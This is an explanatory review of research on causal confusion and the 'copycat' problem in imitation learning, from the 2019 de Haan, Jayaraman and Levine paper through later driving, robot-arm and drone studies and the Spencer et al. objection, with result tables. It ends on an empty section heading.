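# Causal confusion in imitation learning: what later research made of the 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine

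## The 2019 paper: more information can make an imitator worse

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or another program that already plays a game well. This can fail through causal confusion, in which the program bases its actions on something that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and drew the odd conclusion that an imitator can perform worse when it is given more information. Researchers in robot control and autonomous driving have since narrowed that claim, disputed parts of it and built on it.

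### Cloning an expert

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. The designer records what the expert observed and did at each moment, then trains a policy (a function from observations to actions, now usually a neural network) to predict the action from the observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is an offline method because it needs only the recordings.

Supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of examples it was trained on. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. One small mistake can lead it into situations that the expert never entered, where it is likely to make another. This mismatch between the expert's situations and the learner's is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in some papers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret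 Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If a policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and the loss at each step is at most one unit, then its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10 units, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act during training. The current policy runs in the environment, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. The method requires an expert who remains available during training.

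*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that does not need an expert to be available during training. The policy acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its behavior from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make the two harder to distinguish, and the cycle repeats (*Imitation Learning*, 2021). DAgger and GAIL are both on-policy methods, meaning that they train on situations the learner's own actions produce.

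### The brake light

By 2019 distribution shift was a familiar concern, but careful engineers were still getting good results from behavioral cloning. De Haan and colleagues argued that distribution shift causes a particular problem that people had overlooked, and they introduced it with the example of a car.

Two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Network A gets images of the windshield and the dashboard, while network B gets the same images with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the expert's recorded actions well, but on the road B drives properly and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The paper gives this as an illustration and reports no measurements for it.

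A made-up example shows why training does not catch the mistake. An expert brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200 frames of video, and a light shows whether the brake was down one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99 percent accurate. It will score just as well on recordings that the designer held back for testing. But a car that follows this rule and sets off with the brake released will never brake, because the light will never come on.

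The light still predicts the expert's braking in every new recording of the expert, so the imitator's failure is not overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. The 2018 workshop version by de Haan and colleagues makes this distinction explicitly.

The paper generalizes the example with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The expert's action A depends on some of the current inputs X₁ to Xₙ, which are its causes, and does not depend on the rest, which are nuisance variables. Arrows also run to every input from Z, the previous state together with the previous action. The paper calls Z a confounder, a common cause that makes its effects correlate, though later authors dispute that the word fits here. In the car, Z includes the pedestrian who stepped out a moment ago and the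 driver's first press on the brake. The pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver keeps braking, and the first press has lit the lamp. The lamp and the braking are therefore correlated in the recordings, although no arrow runs from the lamp to the braking. When the imitator drives, its own actions replace the expert's in Z, and the correlation can vanish.

Causal inference has a notation for the difference. The expression p(A | X = x) is the distribution of the expert's action when the inputs happen to have the value x. In p(A | do(X = x)), somebody sets the inputs to x from outside, an intervention that cuts every arrow leading into them. A lit lamp makes it likely that the expert is braking, but switching the lamp on by hand does not make the expert brake. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" treats distribution shift as an intervention on the inputs, so a policy that gets p(A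 | do(X)) right will withstand the shift. It also proves that a learner whose action distribution matches the expert's under every such intervention must have the right arrows into A. Once the arrows into X are cut, the inputs that still affect A are exactly those with an arrow to it, so two models that agree on all interventions have the same arrows into A. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that the graph shows every independence in the data.

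The published text calls the resulting failure causal misidentification. The title and the earlier drafts say causal confusion, and that name stuck.

### Five tasks with the previous action added

To measure the problem that the brake light illustrates, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine added a nuisance variable to five standard tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari games, which the policy plays from the screen image. The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

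In the "confounded" condition, the policy also received the previous action, as one extra number in MountainCar, three in Hopper and a small digit in a corner of the Atari screen. The authors picked this variable because consecutive expert actions are usually similar and because any policy with a memory has some access to it. Most of the later research concentrates on the same variable. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra numbers, and the Atari screens were left unchanged. Both conditions used the same demonstrations and architecture. The noise is a sensible control because it ensures that having more inputs cannot by itself explain a difference in MountainCar or Hopper.

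With the original inputs, the policy's reward rose toward the expert's as demonstrations were added. With the previous action added to the inputs, the policy needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The size of the drop varied considerably between games. In the first preprint, de Haan and colleagues report that the score fell from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong and from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown, but only from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro.

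Prediction error on held-out expert data did not show which policies would perform badly. The main text reports that this error was near zero for all policies, though an appendix describes it more cautiously as "frequently near-zero". Pong is stronger evidence, because the confounded policy predicted held-out expert actions more accurately than the original one and still played worse. The earlier workshop version reported the same result for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

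### The driving evidence

Adding a nuisance variable on purpose shows only that the failure is possible. For evidence that it also occurs when nobody has added one, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* cites work on driving, where several groups had already noticed that policies trained by imitation drove worse when given information about the past. It reprints figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also showed the car's own recent path.

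| Orientation of the plan | Own path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

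Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts held-out expert actions, so lower is better. An intervention means the game's own driver took over because the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. The 2019 paper reprints only the direction-of-travel rows. In those, the policy with history predicts the expert better than the policy without it, but drives little more than half as far between interventions and collides nearly twice as often. The collision figures have a wide spread, but the north-up rows show the same pattern. The pattern appeared even though Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds so that the data would include recoveries from error.

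De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is prevalent in realistic settings, which goes somewhat beyond what the table shows. Wang and colleagues blamed behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and neither paper reports testing whether the policies with history relied on their own past motion. Another result from the same experiment fits causal confusion less well. Adding a road map to the direction-of-travel plan cut the distance between interventions to 218.94, while perplexity got slightly worse, at 1.010. So an extra input can apparently hurt driving without the improvement in prediction seen in the brake-light case.

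### The remedy, step by step

If the imitator fails because it uses the wrong inputs, one remedy would be to identify the right ones from the recordings. Standard causal discovery algorithms test whether an input still carries information about the action once Z, the previous state and action, is known. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tried that test on MountainCar. The two real causes, the car's position and velocity, share 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted nuisance variable shares 0.654. Given Z, the three figures drop to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would discard the real causes along with the nuisance variable. Position and velocity add nothing because they follow exactly from Z. The faithfulness assumption fails here, and the researchers expect it to fail in many realistic tasks. They concluded that the learner has to experiment.

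Their method starts from a list of inputs, each of which should represent one meaningful factor. Individual pixels don't, so for the Atari games they trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty during training encourages each number to capture a separate factor. In the final version, this disentangled code had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

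The next step is to train a single network that covers every possible choice of inputs. Each of the n inputs is either a cause or not, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. MountainCar has three inputs, including the previous action, which gives 8 graphs, and Hopper has 14 inputs, which gives 16,384. A mask G, a string of n zeros and ones, represents each graph. In MountainCar the correct mask is 110, which keeps position and velocity and excludes the previous action. During training, the computer draws masks at random, multiplies the inputs by the mask so that the excluded ones become zero, and feeds the network both the masked inputs and the mask itself. The policy for mask G is f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X is the vector of inputs and ⊙ multiplies element by element, and all 2ⁿ policies share the same parameters.

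The paper offers two ways to search the family for the right member. In policy execution, the learner draws a mask, plays a whole episode with it and records the total reward. A linear regression on the results so far gives each input a weight, and the next draw favors masks whose inputs have high weights. The probability of drawing mask G is proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where w is the list of weights. The regression estimates n weights instead of 2ⁿ separate scores, which keeps the search feasible with 30 or 50 inputs, but it assumes that each input adds its own fixed amount to the score. After the last episode, the method returns the most probable mask.

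With expert queries, no reward is necessary. The learner acts with a mixture of masks and asks the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most. It then judges each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers. Both searches give up the main convenience of behavioral cloning, because they need practice in the environment and either a score at the end of each episode or an expert available to answer queries.

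### What the remedy achieved

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution closed most of the gap between the confounded and original conditions within tens of episodes, and de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine confirmed that it had settled on the correct inputs. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Querying the expert also found the correct inputs in both tasks and beat DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

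The Atari results are more mixed. The first preprint reports the scores after 1,000 episodes of policy execution, with a 30-number code in all three games. "Dropout" in the last row is an earlier remedy from driving research that hides inputs at random during training and does not use the search.

| Condition | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, learned code | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
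| Confounded, learned code | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Confounded, learned code, search over masks | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Confounded, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The search recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half of it in Enduro, and in UpNDown it did better than the original inputs in the same compressed form. But a policy that played UpNDown from the uncompressed screen scored 80.9, so compressing the image had already lowered the score by about a third. Expert queries did not help in any of the Atari games, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attribute to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

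The method also assumes that each input represents a separate factor. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) tests how much this matters by applying a random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each number the policy receives is a blend of position, velocity and previous action. Blending lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of policy execution, and by considerably more, from −140 to −165, after 20 expert queries. One reviewer on the paper's NeurIPS page welcomed this experiment but doubted that the searches would be practical outside a simulator, because an expert may find it hard to say what to do in a state presented out of context, and running a half-trained policy to collect rewards may be dangerous.

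In an appendix, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine report that GAIL's learning curves on the confounded and the original inputs did not differ significantly, and they conclude that causal confusion "is not an issue with GAIL". A reviewer suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different situations from the expert's, and the discriminator detects the difference. If so, training in the environment can solve the problem without the causal graph that the paper's own remedy uses, though it takes far more episodes. The evidence is thin, because Hopper was the only one of the five tasks where GAIL worked. GAIL stayed at chance level on the Atari games, and they did not run it on MountainCar, whose discrete actions standard versions cannot handle.

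The largest gap, which the 2019 paper acknowledges, is that it validated its solution only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings" that imitate the natural settings where it had found signs of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) raises the same limitation and studies policies that can infer the previous action from a history of observations, even when that action is not added to the input.

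## From 2020: policies that repeat the previous action, in robot control and driving

Chuan Wen, Dinesh Jayaraman (a co-author of the 2019 paper) and three others suspected that many of the failures people had met in practice came from the previous action, which the 2019 experiments had added on purpose. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* makes the narrower claim that a policy that sees the recent past often learns to repeat the expert's previous action. The researchers call this the copycat problem.

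Designers have good reason to give a policy past observations, since a single camera image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving. The researchers expect trouble when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes. Two consecutive frames are often enough for that, because the difference between them shows how the car has just moved.

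Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 200 frames and the expert switches once, from brake to throttle, when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right at 198 of the 199 steps after the first, or 99.5 percent. When the policy drives the car itself, it can only repeat its own last action. It infers from two frames without movement that it was braking, so it brakes again, and the car never starts, even after the light turns green.

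### Measuring repetition

To test whether cloned policies do this, the researchers used six standard robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They hid velocities and external forces, so that one observation no longer contained everything the policy needed, and gave it the last two observations instead. They then collected runs by the expert and by the cloned policy, and trained a small network on each set to predict the next action from only the previous nine actions. If the clone's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's, the clone is relying on repetition.

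The clone was more predictable in all six tasks. In Hopper the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, and in Walker2d it was 0.0247 and 0.0046. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. This measure cannot establish cause and effect, because a robot that gets stuck for some other reason will also produce predictable actions. A better test would be to remove the information about the previous action and see whether the robot does better.

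### Removing only the surplus

The remedy in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* splits the policy into an encoder E, which turns recent observations into an internal code e, and a decoder F, which turns the code into an action. A third network, the adversary D, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult.

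The current action aₜ is usually almost the same as the previous action aₜ₋₁, so erasing all information about aₜ₋₁ would also erase much of what the policy needs to predict aₜ. The researchers therefore show the adversary aₜ as well. Because the adversary already has whatever aₜ reveals about aₜ₋₁, the encoder benefits only from removing the remaining information about aₜ₋₁.

They also add an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean μ, the decoder receives a random draw from it, and a penalty grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal. This makes it costly to pass on information that the decoder does not need. The whole objective, averaged over the demonstrations, is

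min over E and F, max over D: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is a prediction error such as squared error, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards imitation, and the second is the bottleneck. The third is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so the adversary is trained to reduce that error while the encoder is trained to increase it. The constants λ and α weight the last two terms.

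The table gives the average reward per episode. The "2019 method" is de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's search over masks, which the researchers reran with 100 interactions with the environment.

| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations with the remedy | 2019 method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | could not run | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,336 |
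| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | could not run | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −68 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 2,428 |

The remedy did better than plain cloning in every task, although in Humanoid it still fell far short of the expert. The 2019 method did worse than plain cloning with two observations in all four tasks where it ran. It did not run on Ant and Humanoid, which have too many input dimensions for it. The researchers attribute its poor results to its need for a representation in which each number stands for one factor.

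The first two columns of rewards fit the 2019 paper's account less well. Seeing more of the past helped plain cloning in five of the six tasks, and in the sixth, Humanoid, the drop was smaller than the variation between training runs. The best-known effect of causal confusion, that more information makes an imitator worse, was therefore mostly absent. The experiments do show that the clones repeated themselves too much and benefited less from the extra observation than they could have. In Hopper, training with the adversary but without the bottleneck raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though the resulting policy's error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times that of plain cloning.

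Some of the improvement has little to do with the previous action in particular. The bottleneck alone, without any information about which variable is the nuisance, raised the reward to 473 in Hopper and 962 in Walker2d. The researchers also found no significant gain when the policy worked from images, so the case that matters most for driving remained unresolved.

### Cars that stay stopped

Driving researchers had encountered the copycat problem before it was named. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) described a planner that the self-driving car company Waymo trained on about 60 days of human driving. Its inputs included the car's own positions over a period of up to eight seconds. They warned that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if its past positions show the car already slowing down, in which case it will never stop when it drives itself. To prevent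 this, they removed the past positions from half of the training examples, keeping only the current one.

The final model drove a real car. To test what it responds to, the researchers ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the model behaved correctly in all of them. But every version they tested used the erased trails, so the experiments do not show how much erasing them contributed.

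A policy can make the same mistake without past frames as input. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on one image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a car that is standing still almost always stays still in the next frame. The network can therefore learn to apply no throttle at low speed, and the car may not start moving again after it stops. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

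More data could make the problem worse. In a town without traffic, where both the streets and the weather were new to the policy, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 100 hours cut the share of successful trips from 91 to 55 percent and raised the share that ran out of time from 4 to 42 percent. In the same town under familiar weather, however, success rose from 66 to 72 percent.

To weaken the link between speed and throttle, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the visual part of the network to detect cues such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. On the new streets and in the new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent in the empty town and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

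### Keyframes and changes of action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), including four of the five people who developed the 2020 adversarial method, proposed a much simpler one in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They reasoned that cloning will favor a copying policy whenever copying produces a lower training error than the policy that would drive best. Copying errs only at the few frames where the expert changes its action, so they gave those frames more weight in training.

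Their method first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. The frames where this network does badly are the keyframes, and they get extra weight when the real policy trains. In the red-light recording, copying the previous action is wrong on one frame in 199. If that frame counts 100 times, copying is wrong on 100 out of 298 weighted frames, about a third, so it no longer gives a low training error. When the weight was too high, the policy learned too little from ordinary frames and sometimes could not keep to its lane.

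*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the network into two streams. The first, the memory, receives the history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, for which knowing the previous action helps little. The second combines the memory's features with the current image and chooses the action. Training the second stream does not alter the memory, so it cannot make the memory carry the previous action again.

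Both groups tested their methods in dense traffic on NoCrash, Codevilla and colleagues' CARLA benchmark, in which any serious collision ends the trip. The policies with history saw the current frame and six earlier ones. The figures are percentages of successful trips.

| Method | Wen and colleagues, speed given | Wen and colleagues, speed hidden | Chuang and colleagues, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
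| Cloning, one frame | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Cloning, with history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| History dropped at random | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversary and bottleneck | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Predicting the change of action | – | – | 52.0 |

When the policy is given the car's speed, adding past frames makes plain cloning worse, as the 2019 paper suggests it would. Without the speed, past frames help, and a policy that sees only a single frame is nearly useless. Whether more information hurts therefore depends a good deal on what the policy already has. Wen and colleagues suspect that past frames helped in this benchmark mainly by revealing the car's speed, which would explain why their method merely matched the single-frame policy when the speed was given. Randomly dropping past frames, an adaptation of the ChauffeurNet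 idea, made almost no difference in the table's results.

Training the memory to predict the change of action gave the best result, but a control experiment by Chuang and colleagues complicates their explanation. They trained the memory to predict the previous action instead, which should be the worst choice if the previous action causes the problem. That version still succeeded on 47.0 percent of trips, more than keyframe weighting did. Separating the two streams may therefore account for much of the improvement, whatever the memory learns.

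For their most direct test of copying, they took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. Plain cloning with history then switched to stopping in 40.88 percent of cases, keyframe weighting in 22.96 percent and their own method in 16.18 percent. Frozen frames also make the vehicles ahead look stationary, so a few of these stops may have been reasonable, but the gap between 41 and 16 percent is hard to explain without copying.

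### Planners and the car's own speed

Many newer driving systems plan a path for the next few seconds instead of choosing a pedal position, but they can also rely on the car's own motion. Researchers use the term ego status for the car's speed, often its acceleration, and the navigation command. The usual test on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) recounts that a model with no camera could score surprisingly well on this test using ego status alone. The test has the same weakness as held-out prediction error in the brake-light example, because the planner's actions never affect the situations it is tested on.

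NAVSIM, a later benchmark, removes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and simulates each planned path for four seconds. Löwens and colleagues removed the cameras from a leading planner and gave it stored data from earlier drives past the same spot, which captured the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 with ego status alone. In most of the scenes they examined where the blind planner stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, the car was already braking when the scene began, which gave the planner a cue to brake, like the lit brake light in the 2019 paper.

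On Bench2Drive, which runs whole routes in CARLA and starts the car in a state that doesn't reveal what it should do next, the same substitution reduced the planner's performance much more. These results are a reason for caution about the other benchmark, but they do not establish that planners ignore working cameras.

Designers have responded by restricting what the planner can take from its own motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that reasons about the scene in one branch without ego status, then combines the result with a second branch that has it. *Not All History Helps* (2026) proposes that planners reuse their own earlier plans selectively, because those plans can mislead them when the car brakes, stops or sets off again. As recently as November 2026, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* listed copying the expert's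 previous action and relying on ego status among the shortcuts that learned planners pick up.

### Robots with longer memories

The evidence on robot arms has become less clear, partly because the policies have changed. Many are now diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a version of the 2020 diagnostic on three simulated tasks. Older policies, which output a single best guess, repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with actions roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable from the previous action than the demonstrators' were.

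Torne and colleagues therefore take the opposite approach to the adversary. They train the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, so it has to keep track of what it has done. On four real-robot tasks that need memory, such as counting scoops, they report an average success rate of 70 percent, against 15 percent for policies without history. Policies that had history but not the extra training task scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

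Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, doubt that long histories are as harmful as such results suggest. They trained close to 200 policies in simulation, with up to 80 past observations, and found that more demonstrations and a better choice of network prevented much of the harm. The type of network that Torne and colleagues had used performed poorly in these tests, which could explain the earlier failures. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues also found that part of the benefit credited to predicting past actions came from another step in the training method, freezing the image-processing part of the network after training it on short histories.

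They guess that long-history policies fail because they overfit when data are scarce, which would be a different fault from copying the previous action. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

A drone study from November 2026 gives much clearer evidence that its policy relied on the previous action. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned an expert on about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. The policy's inputs included the last velocity command, an ordinary engineering choice that recreates the condition de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine set up on purpose. The policy's typical error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 meters per second, yet it failed all 60 missions. Swapping in the last command from a different frame changed the output by 0.85 meters per second, while swapping the image or the goal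 changed it by 0.01.

Withholding the last command did not help, because the policy then copied the drone's measured velocity. DAgger produced the first successes, on 21.1 percent of 180 missions. Further rounds did no better, including those that removed inputs, dropped them at random or weighted keyframes. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little. The largest improvement came from a hand-written safety layer that keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands. It raised the first DAgger policy's success rate to 52.2 percent but did not change the policy's copying.

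## From 2021: the objection that nothing was confounded, and new tests of the claims

Research on the copycat problem largely assumed the 2019 diagnosis was correct and looked for remedies. *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), questioned the diagnosis. The group included J. Andrew Bagnell, one of the three people behind DAgger, and most of its members worked at the self-driving company Aurora Innovation. They agreed that cloned policies often rely on the previous action, and that such policies can score well on held-out data and still fail when they act. But they attributed this to distribution shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs, and thought causality had little to do with it.

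### Whether anything is confounded

A confounder biases an estimate if it is unrecorded. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called Z, the previous state and action, a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner can observe both. They apply a textbook test, which treats inputs X and action A as unconfounded if p(A | do(X)) = p(A | X). They "failed to find true confounders" in the 2019 experiments.

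If Spencer and colleagues are right, plain cloning should work given unlimited data that cover every combination of inputs, because the policy that best predicts the expert is then the expert's own. They cite a 2020 proof that a learner with the same inputs as the expert can always imitate it. They attribute cloning's failures to too little data or a model too weak to represent the expert's policy. Either one leaves some prediction error, concentrated in the few situations where a shortcut is wrong, and feedback makes those situations common once the policy acts for itself. They grant that a hidden common cause would spoil cloning even with unlimited data.

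### The brake light in numbers

The brake-light example shows what each side gets right. Suppose the made-up recording of braking has 1,000 frames, and the expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, for five stretches of 20 frames. The light lags the brake by one frame, so it fails to match the pedestrian's presence only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it. The rules "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" therefore differ in only 10 of the 1,000 frames.

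Ten frames are enough for a learner that recognizes pedestrians perfectly. The pedestrian rule makes no errors and the light rule makes 10, so training favors the right rule, and no hidden cause is involved. But if the network is poor at recognizing pedestrians and gets 20 of the 1,000 frames wrong, the light rule has the lower error, and a longer recording of the same kind would not change that. Spencer and colleagues describe this as the weak-model case.

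The ranking reverses on the road. A car that follows the light and sets off with the brake released never brakes, so it is wrong in all 100 frames with a pedestrian. The imperfect pedestrian rule is still wrong in only about 20 of them. De Haan and colleagues were therefore right that a policy using only the true causes would keep working after the shift, and that held-out error can be lower for the wrong policy.

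The example also shows why the two groups could disagree about the word "confounder". The light on its own is confounded with braking. The expert brakes in 95 of the 100 frames where the light is on, but if somebody switched the light on at random moments, the expert would be braking at only 10 percent of them. Once the learner also knows whether a pedestrian is there, the light gives no further information about braking. So the 2019 term is correct for a single input, but the objection is correct when all the inputs are considered together.

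De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine do not appear to have published a direct reply, although Spencer and colleagues thank Jayaraman and Levine for discussions. The closest to a reply is a passage in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), by Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues. They describe the 2019 paper as assuming a fully observed state and distinguish it from their own work on hidden confounders. They also list Spencer and colleagues among those who have discussed the 2019 problem "under various names". De Haan thus seems to accept the premise of the objection without treating it as a refutation. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), likewise treat feedback-driven covariate shift and the copycat problem as variations of one problem.

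### Three regimes

If the problem comes from limited data and weak models, its severity should depend on the task. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy one, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data its error rate ε in situations the expert encounters falls to zero, leaving no errors to compound.

In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the learner can reach situations that the expert never enters. The recordings do not show how to recover from those situations. Over T steps, the extra cost can grow to T²ε, the worst case that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had derived. Avoiding this growth requires an expert who answers queries during training.

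Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks lie in between, in what they call the Goldilocks regime. The network still falls short, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert enter the same situation. A policy that errs at rate ε in the expert's situations then errs at a rate of at most Cε in its own. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Adding up over T steps gives

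J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where J is the expected total cost, π the cloned policy and π\* the expert's. In the illustrative recording, the expert meets a pedestrian with the light off in 5 frames, and the car that follows the light does so in 100, so C is 20. The light rule's error rate is 0.01, and u is 1 if cost simply counts wrong actions. The bound for 1,000 frames is therefore 200 wrong actions, compared with the actual 100.

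For this middle regime they propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how much more often it enters each recorded situation than the expert did. It then retrains the policy, weighting each example by that ratio. In the illustrative recording, the five frames with a pedestrian and no light would count 20 times each, so the light rule would stop looking accurate. If the weights are exact, the policy's performance gap with the expert grows only in proportion to T. Keyframe weighting, from the copycat research, emphasizes some of the same frames without a simulator.

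The argument about unlimited data helps little in practice. Lee's drone policy still copied the last command after training on millions of frames, because the result depends on how many examples there are in which the shortcut and the right rule give different commands.

### Rerunning the benchmarks

Spencer and colleagues also argued that the field's usual benchmarks are too easy to settle such questions. They cloned experts on common control tasks, using 25 recorded runs for each, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. In an appendix, they added the previous action to the inputs, as in the 2019 paper.

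| Task | Expert | Plain cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 | – |

Plain behavioral cloning performed nearly as well as the expert on almost every task, including Hopper and MountainCar, the two control tasks from the 2019 paper. Adding the previous action did not hurt performance on MountainCar. Rewards fell in Walker2d and Ant, but the drop was smaller than the variation in results.

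This is an incomplete check on the 2019 experiments. MountainCar is the only one of the five original tasks with a published figure for cloning with the previous action. The appendix has no such figure for Hopper, and neither table includes an Atari game. Spencer and colleagues' only general statement about the 2019 experiments is that repeating them with stronger optimization and different models "produces reasonable results". The MountainCar figure doesn't contradict the earlier paper outright, since de Haan and colleagues had found that some policies given the previous action catch up when they have many more demonstrations. The tables contain no scores for ALICE because cloning left so little room for improvement.

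### The action symbol on more Atari games

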